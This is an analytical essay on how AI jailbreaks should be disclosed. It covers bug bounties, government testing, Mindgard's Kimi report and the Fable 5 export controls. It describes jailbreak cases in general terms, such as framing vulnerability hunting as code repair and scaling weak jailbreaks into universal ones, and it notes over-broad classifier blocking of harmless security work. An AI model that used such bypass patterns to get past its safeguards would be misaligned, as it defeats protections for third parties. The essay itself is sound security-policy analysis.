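Some evidence suggests that jailbreaks expire. *JailMeter* (2026) reports a retest of 11 methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families, in which success rates were generally lower on newer models. Some methods also did much worse than their inventors had reported, partly because the retest didn't count answers that sounded cooperative but didn't fulfill the original request. Some of the earlier successes may therefore not have been real. The retest also compared different models, not the same model before and after a fix,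 so it doesn't show how quickly a company can block a particular jailbreak.

A finder who publishes jailbreak prompts can't take them back if the fix fails. Maple and colleagues therefore treat every release as irreversible and judge it by the worst realistic harm instead of the typical harm. If the access a jailbreak gives reliably expired, a finder could keep the prompts secret for a few months and then publish them, as security researchers do with software flaws. Life-science rules, under which a scientist may have to withhold a method indefinitely, would then be needlessly strict.

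### How long the hazard lasts in four cases

The security approach works best for a jailbreak that affects a single hosted model, once the company has fixed it. But if a new classifier stops 99% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts still has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Account monitoring should catch many people before then, but the finder should still test whether persistence or small variations defeat the fix. If neither does, the prompts are of almost no use to an attacker.

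A technique that transfers to other models remains dangerous until the slowest company has blocked it. "Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations" attributes transfer to similarities in how models represent information internally, which no company can remove on its own. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, treats universal jailbreaks as a coordination problem rather than a bug in one vendor's product. If five companies each have an independent 90% chance of blocking the technique within three months, the chance that all five will have done so is only 59%. The finder may also have tested only two of the five models and not know that the others are vulnerable.

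A type of attack can outlast any particular set of prompts. Researchers at the AI Security Institute wrote that their attack was not "a one-off vulnerability that can be patched," because it exploits basic properties of classifiers. They told the affected companies at least six weeks before publication but did not wait for a complete fix, which might never have come. They thought defenders needed to know that they should look for suspicious patterns across many requests, not just check each exchange separately. They also suspected that sophisticated attackers were already exploring similar methods. Their decision to publish seems reasonable as long as the details they left out are hard to reconstruct.

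A jailbreak for an open-weight model will keep working indefinitely on downloaded copies. But a determined attacker can train the safeguards away, so the jailbreak prompts mainly help people who lack the skill to do this and can't find a copy that someone else has altered.

The capability of the open-weight model therefore matters more than whether anyone has published a jailbreak for it. *Policy Pulse* reports that a US government evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, about eight months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. If that gap persists, a jailbreak of a leading hosted model might stop giving cyber uplift within a year, even if nobody fixes it. Attackers could get the same help from a downloaded model, so the public would be no safer.

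The remaining case is dangerous text that a researcher has already copied into a paper's appendix. If the text is accurate, it is much like a published pathogen method. Fixing the model doesn't remove it, and withdrawing the paper may not either, since readers and archives may have copies. Developers might also train later models on it. The researcher can't assume that the jailbreak made the text inaccurate. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports a technique that reduced the capability of three Claude models by less than 5%. The prompts in the same appendix might become harmless within a year, but the weapons content would not, so the caution used in the life sciences most clearly applies to that content.

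### Whether a general technique is worse than one biological result

Someone could argue that jailbreaks deserve stricter secrecy than a biology paper even if they expire. A paper on one virus mostly helps people who want to work with that virus or its relatives, while a sufficiently general jailbreak might unlock help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Maple and colleagues designed their benchmark on the basis that one attack mechanism can target every type of hazard. Lewis and colleagues, writing about biology, observe that the hardest part of the problem may be an innovation with broad applications rather than an experimental result. A general technique could also become more dangerous over time if it keeps working on newer, more capable models.

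Expiry only partly answers this argument. An attacker with three months of access can save hundreds of answers on many subjects. When the company fixes the jailbreak, the attacker keeps those answers and only loses the ability to get more. That could be a serious loss for a novice whose laboratory work takes longer than three months, but it hardly matters to someone who needs only a weekend to carry out a cyber attack.

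Jailbreak techniques that seem general often work on fewer models and subjects than they appear to. Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks, ran them on ten models, and found that the results varied sharply from model to model. Companies can also guard different subjects with different classifiers, as Anthropic does for biology, so a technique that gets past one classifier may fail against another. A finder who has tested only biology questions doesn't know whether her jailbreak works on other subjects. Even a jailbreak that works on every subject gives access only to the model's knowledge, which was not enough for most novices in the mid-2025 laboratory trial.

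A general jailbreak can also help defenders, because a developer who understands it may be able to strengthen its safeguards in every domain. A method for altering one virus, by comparison, may not lead to any defense. A jailbreak's breadth is therefore a good reason to tell developers quickly and keep the prompts secret for longer. It justifies keeping them secret permanently only if a fix is unlikely, or if too many people run vulnerable copies for a fix to reach them all.

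## How companies and researchers handle these jailbreaks now

People who find a jailbreak can already warn some of the largest companies quickly while keeping their prompts secret. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for universal jailbreaks in biology, but participants must apply to join a program and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Selected experts and government institutes also test models in private. Bounties come from computer security, but the secrecy of these programs is closer to life-science practice and in one respect stricter.

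### Bounties for biological jailbreaks

A bug bounty is a reward that a company pays outsiders for reporting a flaw. In August 2025, OpenAI began taking applications for a bounty on GPT-5. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten test questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts (OpenAI, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program*, 2025). A second round, with five questions, opened in April 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

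Anthropic has also raised its rewards. In an early round, it offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in several high-risk areas, including cyber attacks. A later round, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and paid up to $25,000. The current terms, in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), offer up to $35,000. Anthropic runs the program through HackerOne, which manages bounties for other organizations.

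| | OpenAI, July 2026 | Anthropic, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Universal jailbreaks for biology, starting with GPT-5.6 | Universal jailbreaks that get past the classifiers and draw out detailed answers about biological threats |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| Partial success | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion | A sliding scale, based on how detailed and accurate the answers are |
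| Who can join | Selected applicants, who give their name, affiliation and experience | Selected applicants with a HackerOne account |
| Confidentiality | Non-disclosure agreement | Non-disclosure agreement, which also covers jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed |
| Results given in the terms | None | None |

Rewards have grown, but the programs now cover fewer subjects. OpenAI's 2025 test covered both biology and chemistry (*GPT‑5 bio bug bounty*, 2025), while OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 programs name only biology. Someone who finds a jailbreak for chemical weapons would have to try a more general channel, such as OpenAI's separate safety bounty. Anthropic launched another program for cyber jailbreaks after Amazon reported a weakness in Fable 5.

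A bounty that covers only one model can also miss jailbreaks that work on others. The 2025 bounty covered "GPT-5 only." *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (NBC News, 2025) describes a simple jailbreak that failed in all 20 of the reporters' tests on GPT-5. It worked 49% of the time on GPT-5 mini, which ChatGPT switched to when users reached certain limits, and 93% of the time on o4-mini, an older model still available in ChatGPT. According to the article, OpenAI had asked for vulnerability submissions that August, and the reporters sent in their findings. On a strict reading of the bounty's terms, their jailbreak would not have qualified, although it worked on models that ordinary ChatGPT users could reach.

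Changes to the test make different rounds hard to compare. Suppose a technique gets an answer to each question 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would clear five questions in one attempt about 59% of the time, but ten only about 35%. The newer questions might be harder, which would offset some or all of the difference. OpenAI keeps the questions confidential, so an outsider can't tell whether the 2026 test is harder to clear than the 2025 one.

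The April 2026 terms also promised the full reward only for the first universal jailbreak. Someone who later found the same technique would have less reason to report it, even though a duplicate report is useful evidence that attackers could find it too. Anthropic pays for each "novel" jailbreak, which creates a similar problem. Either company could pay a small fixed sum for duplicates.

Neither set of terms gives the number of participants, the number of universal jailbreaks they have found or the time the fixes took. Anthropic published more about a public challenge it ran in February 2025, in which four participants got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In June 2026 the software developer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic still said nobody had found a universal jailbreak of its Claude Mythos model (Willison, 2026). That may well be true, but the silence of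 bounty participants is no evidence for it, because a participant who knew of one would need Anthropic's permission to disclose it.

### Confidentiality and rival companies

OpenAI's April terms put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic lets participants say that the program exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to discuss almost anything else, including the test questions, the classifiers and the models. Anthropic may store, share and publish what they submit, with no time limit.

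Secrecy about the test questions and any prompts that still work is easy to defend, since they could help an attacker. Permanent silence about a jailbreak that no longer works is harder to justify. The agreement doesn't distinguish weapons content from the general reason a classifier failed, which other developers could learn from.

The bounties restrict publication more than the life-science rules that American institutions followed until 2026. Under the 2024 policy, a scientist might still publish dual-use research of concern in full, and a government agency had to approve any restrictions. A bounty participant deals only with the company whose safeguard failed, and that company has an interest in keeping quiet about embarrassing results as well as dangerous ones.

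The programs control the amount of dangerous material that testing generates quite well, because the company supplies the questions and participants don't have to invent their own. Anthropic also gives participants free access to a model with its latest classifiers, for authorized testing only, so they have clear permission for the work. The independent finder in the earlier example didn't have that permission, because she found her jailbreak before applying to any program.

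Her technique also seems to work on a rival company's model, but if she submits it through Anthropic's program, the terms forbid her to disclose it elsewhere without Anthropic's consent. She could write to the rival before she signs anything, but a finder who hasn't read the terms closely might not know to do that. A company that cares about the public should consent at once if she asks to tell the rival, but it would be simpler if the terms allowed reports to other affected developers from the start.

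The companies could also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A jailbreak that transfers between models is worth sharing because one report could lead several companies to test their classifiers.

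Under this arrangement, the companies share the information among themselves, so a finder may never learn whether her report reached the rival. The six members at the time of the agreement were all American, and a jailbreak can work just as well on a model from a company outside the group. The members also have to trust one another with working prompts. It would be safer to circulate a short description of the type of attack widely and send the prompts only to companies whose models turn out to be vulnerable.

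### Hired experts and government testers

Many people who test for biological risks do not compete for bounties. The biosecurity experts in an April 2026 New York Times report, for example, consult for AI companies. According to SFist, one of them, MIT genetic engineer Kevin Esvelt, had spent years testing AI systems and documenting the results. Other researchers confirmed some of what he described.

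Expert testing addresses a weakness of ordinary jailbreak research, because a biologist can judge whether an answer is accurate without passing it to anyone else. The public accounts also omit most of the hazardous detail. SFist summarized how a chatbot helped David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, with a plan to alter a known pathogen, without naming the pathogen or the company behind the chatbot. The biosecurity board requested something similar in the H5N1 dispute, when it wanted the conclusions published without the methods.

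But expert advisers can't make a company follow their advice. Relman was dissatisfied with the safeguards the company added after his tests. Consultants can complain to the company or, if their contract allows it, to a newspaper. One expert told the Times that current protections were like a "flimsy wooden fence."

Government testers have more independence and, in at least one case, far more access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several versions of the company's classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Both continued testing afterward.

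Anthropic gave the testers models with full safeguards, models with none and versions in between. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each added layer of defense. The unprotected models also helped them score harmful answers precisely. Someone outside the company who finds a jailbreak has no unprotected model for comparison and often can't tell whether the jailbreak has made the model less accurate. The testers also saw the classifier's scores, internal documents and lists of known weaknesses, so they could concentrate on the parts most likely to fail.

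The testers found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. They also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic published these results in general terms on September 12, 2025, more than a year ago. Outsiders can still learn more about how the classifiers failed from this account than from the terms of either bounty. But Anthropic was describing its own collaboration, and it had good reason to emphasize weaknesses it had already dealt with.

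The two institutes also examine models from companies that are not their partners. In July 2026 they assessed a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Such testing can help governments judge how worried to be about a model, but it does not oblige the developer to fix anything.

### Pliny's announcement and Mindgard's report

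People outside these programs set their own disclosure rules. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for posting his techniques online, said in July 2026 that he was withholding a universal jailbreak for a disclosure period. If so, he voluntarily adopted a practice from computer security. OpenAI's bounty terms would have barred him from announcing the jailbreak at all, because they restrict disclosure of findings as well as prompts.

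The claim is Pliny's own, and readers of such an announcement can't tell whether the technique is universal, or whether the answers are any good, until the developer or an independent evaluator has tested it. He also decided on his own how long to wait, so the public's protection during that time depended on his patience and on how well he guarded his files.

Mindgard's report to Moonshot is better documented. Mindgard's jailbreak got two models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to discuss biological weapons and assassinations. Most of the dates below come from *Китайски AI модел е дал инструкции за биологични оръжия и убийства*, a summary of the BBC's report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

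| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 16 | Moonshot released Kimi K3 |
| July 27 | Mindgard reported the jailbreak to Moonshot, on the day by which Moonshot had planned to release K3's weights |
| About August 3 | Mindgard sent further information |
| September 12 | Mindgard published its findings, 47 days after the first report |
| Late September | The BBC asked Moonshot for comment, and Moonshot then contacted Mindgard for details |
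| September 29 | The BBC reported the findings |

Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside testing. It told Mindgard that in its own tests, its models usually refused such requests, which doesn't contradict Mindgard's finding.

Mindgard showed that the safeguards could fail but, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*, did not establish whether the answers would work. The finding therefore provides little evidence about uplift. Mindgard also warned that a jailbroken K2.6 could run code on connected computers and reach the internet, which might make it useful for cyber attacks.

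The press reports named the models and the dangerous subjects but not the prompts. That gave potential attackers a target and a reason to try, but the extra danger was probably modest, because Kimi is open-weight and a skilled attacker could remove its safeguards anyway.

Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a deadline of 90 days from the first attempt at private disclosure. That would have been October 25, but Mindgard published its findings well before then. The policy allows exceptions, so early publication did not necessarily break it, but a developer that knew only about the 90 days would have expected more time. The policy's stated purpose is to keep users "informed and able to protect themselves," which does little to protect third-party victims.

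Publicity seems to have mattered. According to 24 Chasa, Moonshot asked Mindgard for more information only after the BBC had approached it. Neither the private reports nor Mindgard's own post had prompted that request. Mindgard describes a similar experience with a flaw in Cursor, a programming tool. It says in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* that Cursor responded publicly only after Mindgard had published the details, more than six months after it first tried to report the flaw privately. These are largely one firm's accounts of its own disputes. Still, in the Moonshot case a journalist's request for comment was enough, and journalists can make such requests without publishing any prompts.

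It is less clear what Moonshot changed as a result. On October 24 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyber attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), which reports the change amid wider fears about AI and hacking. For a model whose weights Moonshot plans to publish, reducing its abilities may protect longer than repairing its refusals. Users can't recover an ability with a clever prompt if the model no longer has it, though they might restore it with further training.

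NBC News published its own jailbreak's success rates for each OpenAI model but withheld the prompt because several models still seemed vulnerable. It also asked Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, to review ten answers about biological weapons, and published her opinion. She found that many individual steps looked correct but seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work together.

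Two of the vulnerable models in NBC's test were open-weight, and the jailbreak worked on them in 243 of 250 attempts. If NBC withholds a prompt until every affected model is safe, it may never be able to publish this one.

### No duty to respond and no common deadline

None of these channels requires a company to answer someone who reports a jailbreak. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty terms set no deadline for a reply or a fix, and Anthropic decides at its "sole criteria and discretion" which jailbreaks interest it. Researchers whose jailbreak falls outside a program's scope may have only a general address to write to, as the cipher attack researchers did when they tried to reach Anthropic.

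Most AI companies offer less than these two. Piao, Li and Woods, of the University of Edinburgh, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Vendors most consistently accepted reports about data access, authorization and model theft, and often excluded jailbreaks.

An earlier version of the research, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), counts 46 vendors that had clarified how they handled AI flaws, 115 that were silent on the subject and 103 that were restrictive. Many of these companies presumably build products on other developers' models, so they might reasonably expect those developers to deal with jailbreaks. But someone who finds a jailbreak may not know which model a product uses, and the vendor is often the only company they can identify.

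The waiting periods vary just as much. Mindgard's standard is 90 days, but it published its Kimi findings after 47. AISI's researchers gave companies at least six weeks. Bounty participants may never be allowed to publish. Each period might suit its case, but developers can't plan around a deadline they learn only when the report arrives, and finders have no accepted standard to cite when a company asks for more time.

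A single deadline for all jailbreaks would not work well either, since 90 days may be more than enough to retrain one classifier but far too short to fix a weakness that several companies share. A common deadline for the company's first reply would be easier to agree on. If a company had not confirmed receipt within a week, for example, the finder could take the report to someone else.

### Who receives reports for the public

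It is not currently obvious who that someone else would be. CAISI and AISI come closest to representing the public, because they are government bodies with security expertise and access to unreleased safeguards. But Anthropic describes its work with them as voluntary, so a company that disliked their conclusions could presumably give them less access. The testing agreements cover what the institutes' own staff find. They don't give independent researchers a way to submit jailbreaks, or give the institutes the power to order fixes.

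Despite its faults, life-science review lets someone other than the scientist and her employer refuse permission. A government office that receives jailbreak reports could be useful with less power than that, because it could independently reproduce findings and publicly confirm them. It would also need biologists with clearance to read the transcripts, whom neither a bounty platform nor most security firms can provide.

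Small and foreign developers are the hardest to fit into these arrangements. A small company may have no security staff, no classifier to retrain and no budget for bounties. A foreign one may distrust a report that comes through the American or British government, especially when those governments are also assessing its models as a possible threat. An established coordinator such as CERT/CC might be more acceptable, and could at least find the right person to contact and keep a dated record of each attempt to reach them. Mindgard had the BBC's help in getting Moonshot's attention, but most finders would not have such help, and a developer with few customers might not care about press coverage.

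## Cyber assistance and the Fable 5 export controls

In June 2026 a jailbreak report reached the US government, and about a day later two of Anthropic's models were offline. The report concerned cyber attacks, and life-science rules fit those less well than they fit biological or chemical weapons.

### Why life-science rules fit cyber badly

Attackers and defenders often want a model's help with the same tasks, such as finding weaknesses in a program or writing a proof of concept, a short piece of code that shows a flaw is real. A security team runs that code to check that a patch works, and an attacker runs it against someone who hasn't installed the patch. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Katie Moussouris, who founded the firm and created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, describes defensive work as a daily loop of finding flaws,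 fixing them and testing the fixes.

If the old definition of dual-use research of concern applied to software, it would cover much of this loop, since an attacker can misuse a working proof of concept with little or no change. Sharma and colleagues' screen suggested that few biology preprints contain sensitive detail, but a committee that applied a similar test to security research would have to review a large share of the field's work.

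Delay also does more harm in cybersecurity than in virology. A virologist who waits 90 days for a review mostly loses time, whereas a flaw in a hospital's software stays open while the committee deliberates, and an attacker may find it. Slow review would therefore take away one of cyber defenders' main advantages, the speed of patching.

Anthropic tried to use that advantage when it introduced its Mythos model in April 2026. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Mythos could find unknown flaws, including some in open-source code that experts had examined for decades, and combine them into complete attacks. Anthropic first gave it to 12 American technology and financial companies through a program called Glasswing, so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. About 40 more software companies joined later. This was a kind of tiered access,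 but to a model rather than a research result.

### People who depend on systems they can't patch

Cyber attacks still have third-party victims. A patient can't patch the hospital's computers, and a household can't inspect the water plant's software or switch to another power grid. OpenAI warned in its August 2026 open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, that attacks would become far more widespread within months, and it named hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk.

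Speed helps these people only if the operator installs the patch. That can take months, particularly if a hospital is reluctant to interrupt equipment that patients need. Until most operators have patched, the case for withholding a working exploit is nearly as strong as it would be in biology.

But restricting the model can harm the same people. A safeguard that stops attackers from finding flaws in hospital software makes patients safer, but it may make them less safe if it also stops the hospital's supplier from finding those flaws, especially when attackers can turn to another model. Large companies can apply for special access, but Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that most of the organizations in greatest need of AI's help will never qualify for Mythos.

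### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times before the release and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

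Within two days, researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Accounts differ on how the government found out. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Andy Jassy, its chief executive, mentioned the finding on June 11 during a White House call about something else, and that officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. But *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the discussions who said that Amazon was responding to a government request for feedback. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

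On Friday, June 12, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. An Anthropic source said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat," with no further details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls that the jailbreak was narrow. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by about 10 p.m.

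Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs an export license. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the law allowed this. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, but he restricted foreign nationals generally. It is also doubtful that someone who only exchanges messages with a model has received an export, since they never see its code or parameters.

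Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the first talks ended in an impasse. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. In exchange, Anthropic promised to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls but did not define what would justify doing so.

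### What the Amazon researchers had shown

Moussouris read the Amazon report because Anthropic asked for her opinion. By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code they had planted flaws in. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but helped with ordinary repairs. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

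Anthropic tried the same problems on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, all of which Anthropic considers less capable than Fable 5, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any of the cyber abilities that set Mythos apart.

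This is good evidence that the output in the report gave attackers no uplift, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. Testing on known or planted flaws is safe because it reveals no new weaknesses, but such flaws are probably easier to find than ones everyone has missed. The underlying model's advantage over its rivals should be greatest on harder flaws. To measure the technique's uplift, someone would have to use it on difficult code and compare Fable 5's results with those of weaker models, but Anthropic's published comparison covers only the flaws in the report.

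### The new classifier and its false alarms

Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor but still trained the new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests then go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws. An attacker who wanted only what the researchers obtained may therefore lose very little, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene. The classifier is more useful against someone who hoped to use the same jailbreak to reach Fable 5's stronger abilities.

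The classifier also blocks more of ordinary programmers' harmless requests, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. Even a low error rate can cause many false alarms, because attackers are rare. In a hypothetical example, suppose that 10 out of 100,000 coding requests use the technique. A classifier that blocks 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop about 10 dangerous requests and 1,000 harmless ones. Any classifier for a rare kind of misuse has this problem, and it is worse in cyber because the harmless requests look so much like the harmful ones.

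Security specialists had complained even before the change. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine incident-response and forensic tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said such transfers happened in under 5% of sessions, but that was an average over all users, most of whom don't work in security.

The burden on defenders has since eased somewhat. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), a September 1 update could give some users roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. By then, defenders had worked with the stricter safeguards for two months.

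### Who had read the report, and who had an interest

Most of the people who argued publicly about the jailbreak had not read the report, and all of those who had read it had some stake in the outcome.

| | Position | Knowledge of the report | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The administration | The jailbreak threatened national security, and Anthropic refused to fix it or pause access | Amazon shared its findings, and a White House official said the National Security Agency (NSA) had looked at them | It was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models |
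| Amazon | Jassy reported the jailbreak but was also worried about the cyber abilities of every leading model | Its researchers wrote it | It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, but also sells its own models |
| Anthropic | The bypass was narrow and gave no special uplift | It reviewed the report and tested the results | It had lost its newest products while preparing to list its shares |
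| Moussouris | The researchers had shown ordinary defensive work, and the controls hurt defenders | She read it at Anthropic's request | Her firm helps organizations manage vulnerabilities |

Amazon has said the least in public. Its spokesperson said that governments often ask large cloud providers about security risks and that Amazon does not share the details. Amazon's investment in Anthropic gave it a reason to protect the company, so the warning is harder to dismiss as an attack on a competitor. Reporting a finding is not the same as asking for a shutdown, and it is unclear whether Jassy expected one.

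The administration had other reasons to worry about Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that officials approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and that the company then told them it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

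Semafor also reported a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nolan (2026) writes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the evidence for this was unclear, and that Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he named CAISI, the government's AI testing center, as the body that makes such assessments. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile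 with an emergency, although strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

Moussouris argues that developers can't remove the ability the researchers used without making the model worse at repairing code. Attackers can use foreign and open-weight models that export controls don't reach, and she expects many of these to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. On this view, the controls took a tool away from defenders without slowing attackers.

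Her first point has held up fairly well. She predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defense, and the new classifier blocked the technique but had roughly that effect. Her second point is more open to question. If rival models were still some months behind, a restriction could have given defenders that much time to patch. But the June controls also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners, who were in the best position to use the time.

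Many of Moussouris's colleagues agreed with her. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter against the controls, which nearly 150 people signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not yet read the report. Their support is therefore better evidence of how much defenders value these models than of how serious this jailbreak was.

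### A decision without an agreed measure

The finding reached the cabinet before Amazon, Anthropic and the government had agreed on its severity. Amodei and the officials were arguing about whether the bypass was narrow and whether it gave attackers anything new. Testing other models on the same code could have given a rough answer to the second question within a day or two. Biologists have no test that quick, since an uplift trial takes months.

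The shutdown was a drastic response to a question that was still open. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases, because every model is vulnerable to jailbreaks of this kind. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the decision could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. A company that expects to lose its product over a minor finding also has less reason to welcome outside testers.

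On the other hand, as Anthropic itself says, governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. Anthropic did not publish its draft severity scale, CJS, until July. On June 12 the main argument for leaving Fable 5 online came from the company that sold it. If the jailbreak had been universal, waiting several weeks for a careful assessment might have been much worse than an unnecessary shutdown.

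A short pause, with the evidence in writing and a fixed review date, would have covered both possibilities. The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had the chance to do anything similar. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote that officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the controls. Anthropic's side describes a 90-minute deadline and an unexplained threat.

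The two sides had no assessor they both trusted, which made the dispute harder to resolve. Anthropic brought in Moussouris, who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and the administration described her as a "radical Democrat." CAISI had the expertise and already worked with Anthropic, but its view of the safeguards became public only after the dispute ended.

Anthropic has since promised to notify the government when it identifies a significant jailbreak and to share the new safeguards for testing. The government is also setting up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and Axios expects it to sort jailbreak reports as well. Neither arrangement helps much with the June problem unless officials and companies agree on which findings justify taking a model offline.

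### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

Export controls had covered defensive security work before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among 42 countries on exports of arms and dual-use technology. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software." Moussouris, who later served on the American technical delegation that renegotiated the controls, says the wording was so broad that it included vulnerability disclosure and incident response. As first written, the controls would have required export licenses for sharing urgent information. Someone who found a flaw might have had to wait for a license before warning a vendor in another country, while the flaw remained unfixed.

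The delegates won exemptions for defensive activity. According to Techzine, Moussouris took part in the renegotiation from 2013 to 2017, and the exemptions let researchers exchange vulnerability information internationally without criminal liability. The original controls were presumably not meant to stop such exchanges, but correcting the wording took about four years.

Moussouris compares the Fable 5 controls with this episode and with the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption as a munition. As a result, browsers and web services shipped with weak encryption, which attackers exploited.

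The comparison with Wassenaar is imperfect. The 2013 wording threatened the exchange of information about flaws, while the June letter imposing the Fable 5 controls restricted access to a model and therefore did not limit whom Amazon's researchers could tell about the jailbreak. The Fable 5 controls also ended after 18 days. But the Wassenaar negotiators wrote exemptions that any researcher can look up, whereas Lutnick's June 30 letter covers only one company, and he can revisit its terms.

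An exemption for defensive purposes is also easier to apply to a report than to a model. When someone who finds a jailbreak sends it to the developer, the recipient and the reason are usually clear, and a rule could allow this without a license. A classifier usually has only the request to judge by, and an attacker can word a request exactly as a defender would.

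## What life-science rules would cost jailbreak researchers

The exemptions for intrusion software took years to negotiate, so anyone who wants life-science rules for weapons jailbreaks should ask in advance how they would burden researchers. Biologists have worked under such rules for more than twenty years, and a few studies have tried to measure their effect. Much of the expense came from running secure laboratories, which jailbreak researchers don't need. But an independent researcher has no institution to handle the paperwork and no grant to pay for it.

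### Research output after the 2001 and 2002 laws

In October 2001 and June 2002, the United States passed two laws restricting access to "select agents," the pathogens and toxins it considers most dangerous. Laboratories had to register any they possessed, and staff who handled them had to pass security checks.

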